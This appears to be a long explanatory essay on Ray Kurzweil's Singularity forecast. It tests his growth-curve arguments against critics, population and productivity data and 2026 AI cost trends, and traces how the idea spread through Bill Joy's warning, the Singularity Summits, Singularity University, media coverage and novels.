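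Kurzweil judges that the change will not be profound enough in the early 2030s but will be in the mid-2040s. AI Impacts found no reason why the change should come at a billionfold increase in intelligence. Doubling the world's supply of intelligence every year would already seem disruptive, so the date of a billionfold increase makes more sense as a latest date than as a best guess.

His own formula shows how much the date depends on this choice. The table uses it to give the year in which annual production of computing capacity would reach various multiples of all human brainpower, if the world spent a constant $1 trillion a year on computing.

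| New computing each year, compared with all human brains | Year |
|---|---|
| Equal | 2026 |
| 1,000 times | 2034 |
| 1 million times | 2042 |
| 1 billion times | 2049 |
| 1 trillion times | 2055 |

For 2045, the formula gives annual production of about 24 million times all human brainpower, and it does not reach his threshold of a billion times until around 2049. The special-purpose chips he mentions elsewhere could make up the difference. Still, 2045 is a round choice within a range of almost 30 years, and the whole range is based only on hardware.

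### A Singularity people could join

Kurzweil expects people to reach the Singularity "through a great many small steps, each seemingly benign and modest in scope", as he put it on the book's website, whereas Vinge thought the world might become unrecognisable within days of the first superhuman mind. Because Kurzweil defines the Singularity by a level on a curve, he can give it a date without knowing which invention will cause it, much as a physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without following any single molecule.

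However, the steps would not stay small for long. Kurzweil imagines scientists who are a million times more intelligent than today's and think a million times faster, so that they make a century of progress in an hour. An unenhanced person would experience this change much as Vinge described. It would seem gradual only to people who had sped up too, which is why merging with machines is central to Kurzweil's account.

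Kurzweil has described the Singularity as a "merger of man and machine". Nanobots in the brain would connect neurons to computers, at first to treat illness and create virtual reality, and later to extend thought. The machine part of a person's mind would double in power at least once a year while the biological part stayed the same. Ten years after the two were equal, the biological part would supply less than a thousandth of the mind's total power.

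In Good's argument, machines far surpass people, who can at best hope that the machines remain docile. Kurzweil offers his readers the chance to become the superior minds themselves, and a way to live long enough to do it. He argues that a healthy diet and existing medicine would keep people alive until the biotechnology of the 2010s and 2020s, which would slow ageing until nanotechnology let them live indefinitely. A middle-aged reader in 2005 could therefore hope to live to see 2045. Kurzweil himself was in his late fifties in 2005 and would be in his late nineties in 2045.

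Kurzweil warned that terrorists could engineer a deadly virus, and that protection from a hostile AI would have to come from "a yet more intelligent AI". He predicted that people who refused to merge with machines would have superhuman minds as "transcendent servants", which would need only a trivial part of their power to look after them. He expected these minds to revere their biological origins, but he gave little reason beyond their descent from human civilisation, and children do not always share their parents' values.

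The merger also raises a problem that Kurzweil himself described. In the 2001 essay he imagined that someone scanned his brain while he slept, built a perfect copy, and then told him his old brain was no longer needed. He would object that the copy was someone else, because he was still there. Yet replacing his neurons a few at a time, as in Moravec's surgery, would end the same way, with a machine version and no biological one. On the other hand, the body constantly replaces its own atoms, and nobody thinks this kills anyone. Kurzweil left the question open. If the copy is a different person, gradually replacing the brain might not provide the survival that makes the merger attractive.

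In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept the 2045 date he had given in 2005. He again denied that the rate of change would become infinite. But he now stressed that "Singularity" is a metaphor for people's inability to comprehend such a radical shift with their present intelligence, whereas in 2005 he had also used it for the nearly vertical part of the growth curve. This brings his use of the word closer to Vinge's. After ChatGPT arrived, he similarly told the NZ Herald that "we can't anticipate what it is going to do" when something is thousands or millions of times more powerful than the brain. He still answered that people would merge with the technology and so improve their own minds fast enough to adapt.

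## Do the growth curves support the conclusion?

The growth curves support part of the conclusion. Computing has become cheaper at a roughly exponential rate for more than a century, and the cost of AI is now falling even faster. But it is hard to tell from early growth where it will stop, and Kurzweil's chart of milestones does not help predict the future. American productivity has mostly grown more slowly since 1970, although his general law suggests it should have grown faster.

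### Exponential or S-shaped?

Modis, the physicist whose milestones agreed with Kurzweil's, has been his most persistent critic on this subject. Fisher and Severini describe their dispute as almost entirely about whether progress is exponential or is only passing through the middle of an S-curve. Early data can't settle the question. If an exponential and a logistic curve start out together, the exponential is higher by a factor of about

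1/(1 − x/K),

where x is the size the logistic has reached and K is its ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling the curves differ by 1%, and at 10% they differ by 11%. Only at the midpoint is the exponential twice as high. If the measurements are uncertain by a tenth, as historical figures often are, nobody will notice a slowdown until growth is a tenth of the way to the ceiling. The midpoint is then only about three doubling times away.

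Early data are just as poor a guide to the height of the ceiling. Suppose two quantities start at 1 and at first double every two years, but one levels off at a thousand and the other at a million. After ten years, the first has reached 31 and the second 32.

In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson grants that Kurzweil knows single technologies level off. Kurzweil expects a new one to take over each time. Modis replies that the whole series also follows an S-curve. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), he fitted both kinds of curve to 27 milestones. He counted a milestone as more complex the sooner the next one followed. On the logistic fit, which is the S-curve, growth was 50.1% complete in 1990. If that is right, great changes will now come further and further apart.

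This fit is also weak because its midpoint falls about where the data end, which makes the entire second half of the curve extrapolation. No one can calculate a milestone's complexity until the next one has happened, so Modis's *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) leaves AI, the last of its 14 milestones, out of the fit. The paper puts the peak of complexity at the present day, which is as convenient as any date Kurzweil has chosen. Modis has written that he has probably fitted more logistic curves than anyone in history, and Fisher and Severini think his faith in them needs the same scrutiny as Kurzweil's in exponentials.

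An S-curve could also level off too late to rule out the Singularity. According to *The "crisis of noosphere" as a limiting factor* (2014), Modis expects computers to reach a maximum of 10^25 some time after 2045, while Kurzweil's forecasts go past 10^50. If the unit is calculations a second for $1,000, as on Kurzweil's charts, 10^25 is a billion times Kurzweil's estimate for a human brain and more than his formula gives for 2045. That limit would rule out his forecasts for the end of the century but not his date for the Singularity.

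Kurzweil has also written about the "knee" of the exponential curve, where growth supposedly turns explosive. Modis and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter both objected that an exponential has no knee. Moving along the curve by one doubling time doubles every value but leaves the shape the same. The bend people see comes from scaling the graph to fit its last value, which keeps the line in the bottom tenth until 3.3 doublings before the right-hand edge. A graph of Moore's law that ends in 1985 seems to bend in about 1978, and one that ends in 2005 seems to bend in about 1998.

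Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, agreed that "an exponential looks the same everywhere" but argued that its effects do not. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 to 20,000 nodes in a year, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, growth at the same rate took the network from 10 million nodes to 20 million, with far greater consequences. This is a good answer, but it means that the turning point is not on the curve, so Kurzweil still needs another reason to think that a particular amount of computing would transform human life.

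### A chart that always points to now

The biologist PZ Myers objected on his blog, Pharyngula, that the events on Kurzweil's milestone chart are arbitrary. The chart counts mammals, primates and humans as successive advances. It could equally list the evolutionary branches that lead to cows, and these would also cluster towards the present, because biologists sort close relatives into finer groups than distant ones. The objection weakens the biological half of the chart more than the half covering human inventions such as writing and the steam engine, which have no equivalent in the history of cows.

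Kevin Drum, who blogged for the Washington Monthly, noticed in 2005 that the chart stopped about 30 years before the book came out. He extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then be arriving about a week apart. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, took this further in 2006, in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. He argued that the chart would have pointed to the present whenever anyone drew it. Benjamin Franklin, drawing it in 1800, would have concluded that the Singularity was happening in 1800. (Franklin had in fact died ten years earlier.)

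The chart has this property because of its axes. Call an event's age T and the time until the next event D. On two logarithmic scales, a line that rises at 45 degrees means D is always the same fraction of T. If the fraction is a half, an event 1,000 years ago is followed by one 500 years ago, then others 250 and 125 years ago, and infinitely many events fit before T reaches zero. But T is zero on whatever date the person drawing the chart counts back from.

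Kelly overstated his case when he claimed that every graph with two logarithmic axes behaves like this. Evenly spaced events would make a horizontal line, and exponential growth makes a curve. Franklin would not have got a straight line from a modern list of events either. Suppose that great events fell 1,024, 512 and 256 years before 2005, and so on. In 1800, the first two would have been 819 and 307 years old, and the gaps after them would have been 512 and 256 years. The gap halves while the age falls by almost two thirds, so the points don't stay on the line. To make his chart point to 1800, Franklin would have had to add recent events that seemed important to him but we have since forgotten.

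The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suspects that people do this. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he first gives his own list of great developments, in which the intervals keep halving over 40,000 years and converge on about 2040. He then advises readers to be skeptical of it, because he was born in 1963 and would like to see the end of the series. He imagines a historian in 1525 who looks back on the first European printed books of about 1444, the discovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. By the same pattern, history should have converged in 1540.

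Schmidhuber suggests that people and history books may give equal space to periods that get exponentially longer further back in time. In a list of events, the last 80 years might then get as many entries as the 160 years before them. A list made this way in any century would seem to show acceleration, whether or not anything had sped up.

Kurzweil used 15 lists by other people, which reduces the influence of any one person's taste but can't remove a bias they all share. Schmidhuber points out that Kurzweil's historians were all contemporaries, and much of the data came through Modis's research.

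Kurzweil called Drum's extension "utterly invalid", because one can extend a straight line into the future only if the time scale is linear. He is right, because equal steps on a logarithmic scale of years before the present lead from ten years ago to one year ago and then to five weeks ago, but never reach the present or the future. He added that such graphs were meant only to show that change had sped up in the past. If so, his chart, which he called "Countdown to Singularity", doesn't support any date for the Singularity.

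### Friday 13 November 2026

World population is better evidence that history has accelerated, because counting people does not require deciding which events matter. The best-known failed projection of growth to infinity was also based on world population.

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, began with the usual equation for a population of size N,

dN/dt = a × N,

where a is the birth rate minus the death rate. If a is constant, growth is exponential. For fruit flies in a milk bottle, a falls as the bottle fills up, and the result is a logistic curve. The three, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, thought that people were different because they communicate. A larger population can organise itself better against nature, so a might rise with N. They assumed that

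a = a₀ × N^(1/k),

and this leads to a hyperbola:

N = C/(t₀ − t)^k.

They then collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found the values that fitted best:

N = 1.79 × 10^11/(2026.87 − t)^0.99.

The estimates differed from this curve by about 7% on average. On the curve, population doubles in about half the time that remains before the end date, 2026.87. That decimal corresponds to Friday, 13 November 2026, which would have been von Foerster's 115th birthday. The exact day was a joke, since the stated margin of error was five and a half years.

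The forecast was at least half serious, though. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, with the population figures of his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. They argued that technology had always fed the growing population and would do so for at least three more generations, so people would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* presented von Foerster as the latest person to "cry extinction of the human race", though with equations instead of a mystical revelation. To avoid this outcome, he and his colleagues proposed cutting the average family to just over two children.

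The table compares their formula with United Nations estimates, in billions of people.

| Year | Formula | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

Writers give different dates for the departure from the curve because the growth rate fell below it long before the total population did. Annual growth peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and fell below the formula's rate in the mid-1970s. But there were already more people than the formula predicted, so the total took another 20 years to fall behind. Umpleby's 1987 paper was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that the population was still ahead in 1994. *End of the world in 2026?* dates the departure to around 2000.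 On November 13, 2026, the world had about 8.3 billion people.

The growth stopped because most people chose to have fewer children as they became richer and better educated and gained access to contraception, not because of anything outside humanity. The model had one variable and left out these decisions, which eventually mattered most. It also fit the previous two thousand years less well than it seemed to. Yakovenko refitted the data up to 2023 in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* and found that growth became hyperbolic only around 1700.

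Von Foerster and his colleagues reassured readers that they were extrapolating only 4% beyond their last observation. That was true in years, but a hyperbola doubles infinitely many times in that last 4%. Kurzweil's forecast is less extreme. By his 2001 formula, the computing power that a dollar buys doubled about 52 times between 1900 and 2005, and it would have to double about 45 more times by 2045. His forecast therefore extends the record by two fifths in years but by almost nine tenths in doublings.

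### Do discoveries get harder?

In *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), Jonathan Huebner, a US Navy physicist, took more than 7,000 important innovations from a history of science and technology and divided the number in each decade by world population. The rate peaked in 1873 and by 2005 had fallen to about seven a year per billion people, the same as in 1600. He expected it to fall to the level of the Dark Ages by 2024. The number of patents granted to Americans, relative to population, peaked in 1915.

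Dividing by population makes a large difference. Seven innovations a year per billion people came to about four a year in 1600 but about 45 in 2005, because there were twelve times as many people. The count per head is the right one for judging whether discoveries are getting harder, but the total matters more for judging how fast the world is changing.

Kurzweil replied that Huebner's list was arbitrary and that arbitrary measures give meaningless results. That is fair, but critics say the same about his own milestones. The patent rate has also passed its earlier peak. Americans received about 510 patents per million people in 2019, compared with the roughly 430 per million that the US Patent Office granted to Americans and foreigners combined in 1915. Changes in patent law and business habits make such comparisons doubtful, whether they show a rise or a decline.

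Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a narrower argument in *Technology Review* in 2011, about the software that human-level AI would need. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, that software would have to come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating brains, or from building an equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves doubted that any of these would succeed by 2045, because of what they called the "complexity brake". The more scientists learn about a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need to learn more, so progress slows as understanding deepens.

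Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen appeared not to have read *The Singularity Is Near* and had ignored its arguments. He repeated that the brain's design must be fairly compact, since it has to fit in the genome. Against the claim that software lags, he cited a standard production planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 in this 43-million-fold improvement, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

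The example shows that software can improve faster than hardware on a problem that mathematicians already knew how to state, but it is poor evidence about how fast people will come to understand the brain. That question turned out to matter less than either man supposed. The complexity brake may well be slowing neuroscience, but engineers built the leading AI systems of 2026 without a detailed theory of the brain. The success of those systems also does little to support Kurzweil's timetable for software, which relied on models of the brain's regions.

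The economist Robert Gordon measured progress by its effect on output. *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) reports that US total factor productivity growth, the part of economic growth that does not come from more work or more equipment, averaged 1.89% a year from 1920 to 1970, 0.57% from 1970 to 1994, 1.03% from 1994 to 2004 and 0.40% from 2004 to 2014. Productivity doubles in 37 years at the first rate and in more than 170 at the last. Gordon argues that growth slowed because electricity, the car, running water and modern medicine could transform daily life only once, and computers and the internet produced a shorter and smaller boost.

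Kurzweil argues that official statistics miss much of the improvement in products, since a new computer may cost the same as an old one and do a thousand times more. Gordon agrees that the statistics miss much, but he thinks they missed even more in the decades before 1970, which included the years when homes first got electric light and indoor toilets. Kurzweil's argument requires the error to have grown enough to hide an acceleration in productivity, and examples from computing alone don't show that it has.

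### What would show up in the economy?

The Australian economist John Quiggin took Kurzweil's book more seriously than most of its critics did. In *Singularity draft review* (2005), he noted at the start that his copy had taken six weeks to arrive from America, as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for a delivery by steamship. He thought technological change had become very slow outside computing and communications. But he saw no sign of a slowdown in computing itself, so he asked what would happen to the rest of the economy if computers kept getting cheaper.

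The answer depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, which measures how strongly people respond to a lower price. If the elasticity is e, then each time the price halves, people buy 2^e times as much, and their total spending changes by a factor of

2^(e − 1).

After 20 halvings in the price of computing, an elasticity of 0.8 would cut spending on it to a sixteenth, while an elasticity of 1.2 would multiply spending by 16. If computing began as 4% of the economy and nothing else changed, it would end at about 0.3% in the first case and 40% in the second. Computing becomes almost free and stops contributing to growth if the elasticity is below 1, but if it is above 1, computing makes up a growing share of the economy, which then grows at closer to the pace of Moore's law. Steady growth of about 3% a year requires a value very close to 1, a condition Quiggin called a "knife-edge".

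Quiggin suggested a reason the elasticity might stay near 1. In weather forecasting, each equal improvement takes exponentially more computing, a pattern also described by Vinge's half-joking "Murphy's Counterpoint". If most problems eventually follow this pattern, cheaper computers will bring only steady gains. In 2005 Quiggin judged that the elasticity was a bit above 1. He was unconvinced that the Singularity was near, but he thought even a small chance of such growth was worth planning for.

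He reissued the review in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*, whose subtitle compared superhuman AI to fusion power, always 20 years away. A second reissue in November, *The singularity and the knife-edge*, applied the argument to the AI boom. If superintelligent agents arrive, he wrote, AI will grow until it takes over the economy. Otherwise it may transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unchanged. Investors would then lose most of the money they have put into giant data centres. He found the second outcome slightly more plausible but added that "no one can tell for sure".

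William Nordhaus, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, looked for signs that such a takeover had begun. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021), he asked whether information technology could make growth accelerate even if innovation did not speed up. In the simulation that Hanson describes in Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, the number of workers stays constant, capital (machines, buildings and software) becomes 10% more productive every year, and capital can replace labour fairly easily. As capital improves, it earns a growing share of income, so the economy increasingly depends on its fastest-improving part and growth speeds up.

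The model makes six predictions about what statistics should show along the way. The forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* summarises the tests.

| Expected as a singularity approaches | Found |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing |
| Capital's share of income heads for 100% | Rising, but about a century away |
| Capital becomes very cheap | Prices outside computing fell only slowly |
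| Capital grows relative to output | It was shrinking slightly |
| Information technology comes to dominate capital | Its share was rising, but more than a century away |
| Wage growth speeds up | It was slowing |

Four of the six tests failed, and the other two put the event after 2100. These results count against Kurzweil more than against Vinge. Kurzweil expects a long series of small steps, which should show up in the statistics well before the change is complete, while a sudden change might not. If machines can do only some of the work in most jobs, people still limit output, and growth hardly rises until machines can do nearly all of the work. Nordhaus's data also predate current AI systems, so they don't test what these systems will do.

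### Computing and AI costs in 2026

The world's total computing capacity has grown much as Kurzweil expected. *Halfway to the Singularity* compares his forecast with independent estimates of that capacity, which grew 42-fold between 1986 and 1993, 81-fold in the next seven years and 130-fold in the seven after that. His double exponential requires the doubling time to shrink, and it fell from about 16 months to 12.

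Computing power per dollar grew exponentially between 2006 and 2021, but the growth rate did not keep rising as it does in Kurzweil's 2001 formula. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), Hobbhahn and Besiroglu of Epoch AI examined 470 graphics processors, the kind of chip that now runs most AI, and found that computing power per dollar had doubled about every two and a half years, or grown roughly 70-fold over the period. Kurzweil's formula gives about 26,000-fold. The comparison is a little unfair to him, because it uses standard arithmetic and AI chips have gained extra speed by working with less precise numbers, but the gap is a factor of nearly 400.

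Much of the more recent growth in capacity comes from increased spending. Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it had grown roughly sixfold, doubling in less than five months. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026), Epoch counted all the chips sold to date and found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips. Epoch expects that pace to slow. Buyers cannot increase their budgets much faster than the economy grows for long, so the part of the growth that comes from spending has to end unless AI makes the economy itself grow far faster.

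The best support for Kurzweil's argument is the falling price of getting a given result from AI. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on a test falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, answering a question on a PhD-level science test with 75% accuracy cost about 30 cents. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop. Chips alone improve far too slowly to explain this, so most of the decline must come from better software and training, where Allen had expected progress to lag. However, Epoch's figure tracks the price of things machines can already do. It is good evidence that human-level ability would become cheap soon after it first appeared, but much weaker evidence about when it would appear.

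## How did it reach a mass audience in the 2000s?

A bestselling book, an annual conference and a well-funded school brought the Singularity to the general public in the 2000s. The first big burst of publicity came in April 2000, when the computer scientist Bill Joy warned in *Wired* that the kinds of technology Kurzweil predicted could wipe out humanity. Far more people heard of the idea than joined its organisations, and much of the coverage was sceptical.

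### Bill Joy's warning

Joy had co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems and was its chief scientist. He and Kurzweil began discussing the dangers of new technology in a bar at Lake Tahoe in 1998. His article, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", dealt with genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Nuclear weapons take rare materials and usually a government to build, but Joy argued that these new technologies would need little more than knowledge. He added that their products could copy themselves, so a few people could start a disaster that nobody could stop. He wanted scientists to give up some kinds of research, which he called relinquishment.

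*Joy to the World*, a commentary on the article, traces the sources of Joy's scenarios about robots. A manifesto by the terrorist Ted Kaczynski supplied the fear that people would grow helplessly dependent on machines. Moravec supplied the idea that robots would outcompete people for land and energy, and Kurzweil the prospect that people would gradually merge with machines.

Little in Joy's warning was new. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, attributed the attention to Joy's warning to his standing as a technologist, and said he had helped alert Joy to the dangers. Readers saw an optimist and a pessimist who both expected robots to surpass people, but Joy had taken much of his forecast from Kurzweil, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

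In the spring of 2000 Hofstadter brought Joy, Kurzweil and others together at Stanford. *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, an eyewitness report by csy on Slashdot, described a packed lecture hall and overflow room. John Holland, who invented genetic algorithms, objected that software had not kept pace with Moore's law, and that predictions 30 years ahead had always failed unless a strong theory supported them. Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, wanted to find out whether the technology would favour attackers or defenders before anyone gave it up. When Joy asked which side biological weapons favoured, Merkle wasn't sure. Hofstadter admitted that he had chosen a panel with no serious doubters.

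Kurzweil wanted to ban only the most dangerous designs, such as machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. He thought that banning whole fields would drive the work underground, where terrorists might be the only experts. He cited computer viruses as a precedent, estimating that the harm they did was less than a thousandth of the benefit of computers and networks. But programmers learned to stop viruses by recovering from repeated attacks, and humanity might not recover from the first lethal attack. Kurzweil answered that people would respond far more intensely to a threat that could kill them.

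The argument went on for months. Karin (2000), who directed a national supercomputing partnership, disagreed with most of Joy's analysis but called the discussion invaluable and noted that it had already reached CNN. Kurzweil and Michael Dertouzos argued in *Technology Review* (*Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*) over whether reason alone can predict the future, which Dertouzos doubted. On the Extropians' list, a message in the thread *Bill Joy: enemy of the Singularity?* made fun of a press comparison with Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt, and its writer suspected that most people associated the name "Joy" with dishwashing detergent.

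### A bestseller with mixed reviews

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* came out on 26 September 2005. By mid-December it was in its fourth printing, had spent a long time at the top of Amazon's science, technology and philosophy lists, and ranked as the year's fourth best-selling science book. These figures come from KurzweilAI's *The Singularity Is Near ranks in top-selling science and tech books* (2005), a notice on Kurzweil's own website. His publisher also calls the book a *New York Times* bestseller. These rankings show that it sold very well for a 652-page work of popular science, but not how many people bought it.

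Reviewers were divided. Janet Maslin of *The New York Times* called the book "startling in scope and bravado" but considered much of Kurzweil's thinking "pie in the sky". His publisher uses the first phrase, but not the second, to advertise the book. In *Nature* the physicist Paul Davies enjoyed the speculation but recommended "a huge dose of salt". The novelist Anthony Doerr wrote in *The Boston Globe* that the book was surprisingly persuasive, while Alex Beam, a columnist at the same paper, wrote that believers had met with "hooting skepticism".

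Kurzweil also promoted the Singularity in about 60 public lectures a year and sought out his critics to answer them point by point, according to Time (2011).

### The Institute and its Summits

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says on its website that its original goal was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. By 2003 Yudkowsky had realised that such an AI would not automatically share human values, and the Institute turned to that problem. So when it began to address a wider public, it was both promoting the Singularity and warning about it.

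The Singularity Institute launched the Singularity Summit in 2006 with Kurzweil and Peter Thiel, an investor and co-founder of PayPal. Its press release, *Singularity Summit At Stanford Explores Future Of 'Superintelligence'* (2006), offered a free one-day event run with a Stanford University programme. An online listing, michaelroyames's *Singularity Summit at Stanford* (2006), gave the hall's capacity as about 1,800. Later Summits lasted two days. The programmes in MIRI's *Singularity Summit* show how wide a range of topics the events covered.

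| Year | Place | Some of the talks |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Stanford | Bostrom on risks to human existence; the environmentalist Bill McKibben on "Being good enough" |
| 2007 | San Francisco | Thiel on financial markets; the roboticist Rodney Brooks on the Singularity as "A Period Not An Event" |
| 2008 | San Jose | Kurzweil debating the science writer John Horgan; Intel's Justin Rattner on Moore's law |
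| 2009 | New York | Chalmers on simulation; the biologist Aubrey de Grey on longer lives |
| 2010 | San Francisco | Demis Hassabis on neuroscience and AI; Shane Legg on measuring intelligence |
| 2011 | New York | The economist Tyler Cowen on "The Great Stagnation"; IBM's David Ferrucci on Watson, a quiz-playing computer |
| 2012 | San Francisco | Vinge on "first movers"; the psychologist Steven Pinker on violence |

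About 600 people attended the Singularity Summit in 2007, according to *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey, 2007). *Machine Intelligence* (Myers, 2009), written for *Forbes*, reported more than 800 in 2009, when a weekend ticket cost $498. If everyone paid full price, ticket sales came to about $400,000. Thiel had given the Singularity Institute more than $100,000 by then. In 2012 the Institute put its usual audience at about 1,000, in a notice that IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, sent to its staff.

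At the Summit, people could hear about the long-term future and mix with scientists and investors. Myers met two hedge fund managers who had flown in from London because they considered the Singularity vital to long-term investment. A talk on self-driving cars was a crowd favourite, and people did not have to believe in superintelligence to enjoy it.

Myers also quoted Ariel Rabkin, a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley, who had stayed away. Rabkin said that nobody he worked with had ever mentioned the Singularity. Some other AI researchers were already interested, however. Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the 2010 Summit and co-founded the AI company DeepMind that year, which Google later bought. The Summit therefore reached people who went on to build leading AI systems, though their attendance doesn't show that it influenced them.

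### A school on a NASA site

In 2009 Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, who ran the X Prize Foundation, launched Singularity University at NASA's Ames Research Park in California, with money from Google and others. Geraci (2010) reports in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* that more than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on the first graduate course. That course lasted nine weeks, and executives could take a ten-day version. Both covered ten fields, including biotechnology, energy, law and finance.

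Diamandis promised executives a "forward looking radar" for seeing how technology might change their industries in the next five to ten years. This was easier to sell than a forecast for 2045, and a customer could find it useful without accepting Kurzweil's date. Geraci concludes from the use of Kurzweil's books as textbooks that everyone there assumed business success would depend on preparing for the Singularity, but a reading list is weak evidence of what the students believed.

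The school itself played down the Singularity. After *The New York Times* ran a long article about it in June 2010, Ismael (2010) replied for the school in *The New York Times explained* that its core goal was to apply fast-moving technologies to global problems. The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and society, called the newspaper's article "credulous and uninformative" and quoted Horgan, who had called it an "enormous puff piece". The journal also noted that people at a transhumanist conference at Harvard were excited about the article simply because it was in the *Times*.

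Google later ended a grant to the school of $1.5 million a year, according to Wikipedia's *Singularity University*. In 2012 the school began converting to a private company.

### Why the Institute dropped the word

In December 2012 Singularity University bought the Summit, along with the Singularity Institute's brand and web domain. In the press release, the Institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, said that the meaning of "Singularity" had "broadened" since 2000 (Singularity University, 2012). The Institute had used the word for self-improving AI, while the University taught energy and entrepreneurship under the same name.

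The Institute agreed to rename itself so that people would stop confusing the two organisations. MIRI (2013) gave other reasons too when it announced the new name. Researchers had said they could feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded narrow or "partisan", and the Institute wanted to hire mathematicians. The word "Singularity" had drawn crowds to the Summit, but it now made it harder to recruit specialists. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) explained that the Institute had spent 12 years mostly building a movement and would now concentrate on research. A commenter in the forum thread *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence Research Institute* approved of the new name because the word "Singularity" had "pretty much lost its meaning".

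MIRI has since moved much further from its founding aim and now campaigns to stop AI development until someone works out how to make superintelligence safe.

### Magazines and films

In June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, a magazine for engineers with a circulation of more than 385,000, published a special report on the Singularity. It included Hawkins's objection about physical limits and a dismissal by Pinker. Geraci counts only two essays in favour, by Vinge and Hanson, and says that most contributors thought the Singularity was far off or impossible. He still treats the report as proof that engineers took the idea seriously. The report is good evidence that the editors expected their readers to be interested, but most of the experts they asked seem to have been unconvinced.

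In July 2009, *The New York Times* ran a front-page story on the subject, headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". It covered a meeting of AI researchers that February at Asilomar, California. One of them, David McAllester, told the blog Computational Complexity that the Singularity could come within a couple of decades and would definitely come eventually. So at least one established researcher expected it, even if Rabkin's colleagues never discussed it.

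*Rolling Stone* profiled Kurzweil in February 2009. The writer did not share his views and quoted several opponents, but the article introduced him to music fans, and the *Chicago Tribune* soon quoted it. According to Geraci, the Tribeca Film Festival accepted 24 films that year from more than 2,200 submissions, including Barry Ptolemy's documentary about Kurzweil, *Transcendent Man*, and its screenings sold out. Kurzweil also made his own film of *The Singularity Is Near*. *Time* judged *Transcendent Man* the "less authorized but more informative" of the two.

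In February 2011 Time put the Singularity on its cover. The article called the idea "a serious hypothesis about the future of life on Earth" and said it was no more science fiction than a weather forecast. That comparison is too generous to Kurzweil, because forecasters can check their methods against the weather every day, while nobody could yet check a method for dating the Singularity. But the article also included critics' views, and it described the atmosphere at the 2010 Summit as a mix of Davos and a UFO convention.

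All this attention went to a very small movement. The World Transhumanist Association, the largest group with similar interests, had almost 5,000 members in 2007. Amor Mundi's *Democracy at the Transhumapalooza* (2007), a post on a blog critical of transhumanism, called it "utterly marginal" compared with its presence in the media. Membership is a poor measure of the audience, though, since people could read Kurzweil's book or watch the film without joining.

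### Novels that doubted it

The decade's best-known novels about the Singularity were much less hopeful than Kurzweil. Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) follows a family through several generations as machine intelligence outgrows humanity. Stross imagined selfish, domineering machines, some of which use uploaded human minds as money, whereas Moravec had argued that antisocial software would sell badly and soon disappear.

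In Cory Doctorow's *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom* (2003), people keep backup copies of their minds, so a murder victim can come back and look for the killer. The murder stems from a dispute over whether a Disney park should replace its mechanical rides with virtual reality. Doctorow treats uploading as an ordinary part of life, and his characters still compete for status. He also gave a talk at the first Summit called "Singularity or Dark Age?"

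Both authors let readers download their novels for free, much as Vinge had let anyone copy his essay. Geraci argues that such stories spread the idea even when they criticise it, because they make it familiar to readers. This is plausible, but he presents no evidence about readers, and familiarity could just as easily have made them wary.

### Into government reports

Geraci also describes how the ideas of Moravec and Kurzweil entered politics. In 2001 the National Science Foundation, which funds much American research, and the Department of Commerce sponsored a conference on combining nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and neuroscience. Its organisers, Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge, argued that enhancing human performance should be a national priority. Both held senior posts at the foundation, and Bainbridge later helped start a group that hoped to make mind uploading possible.

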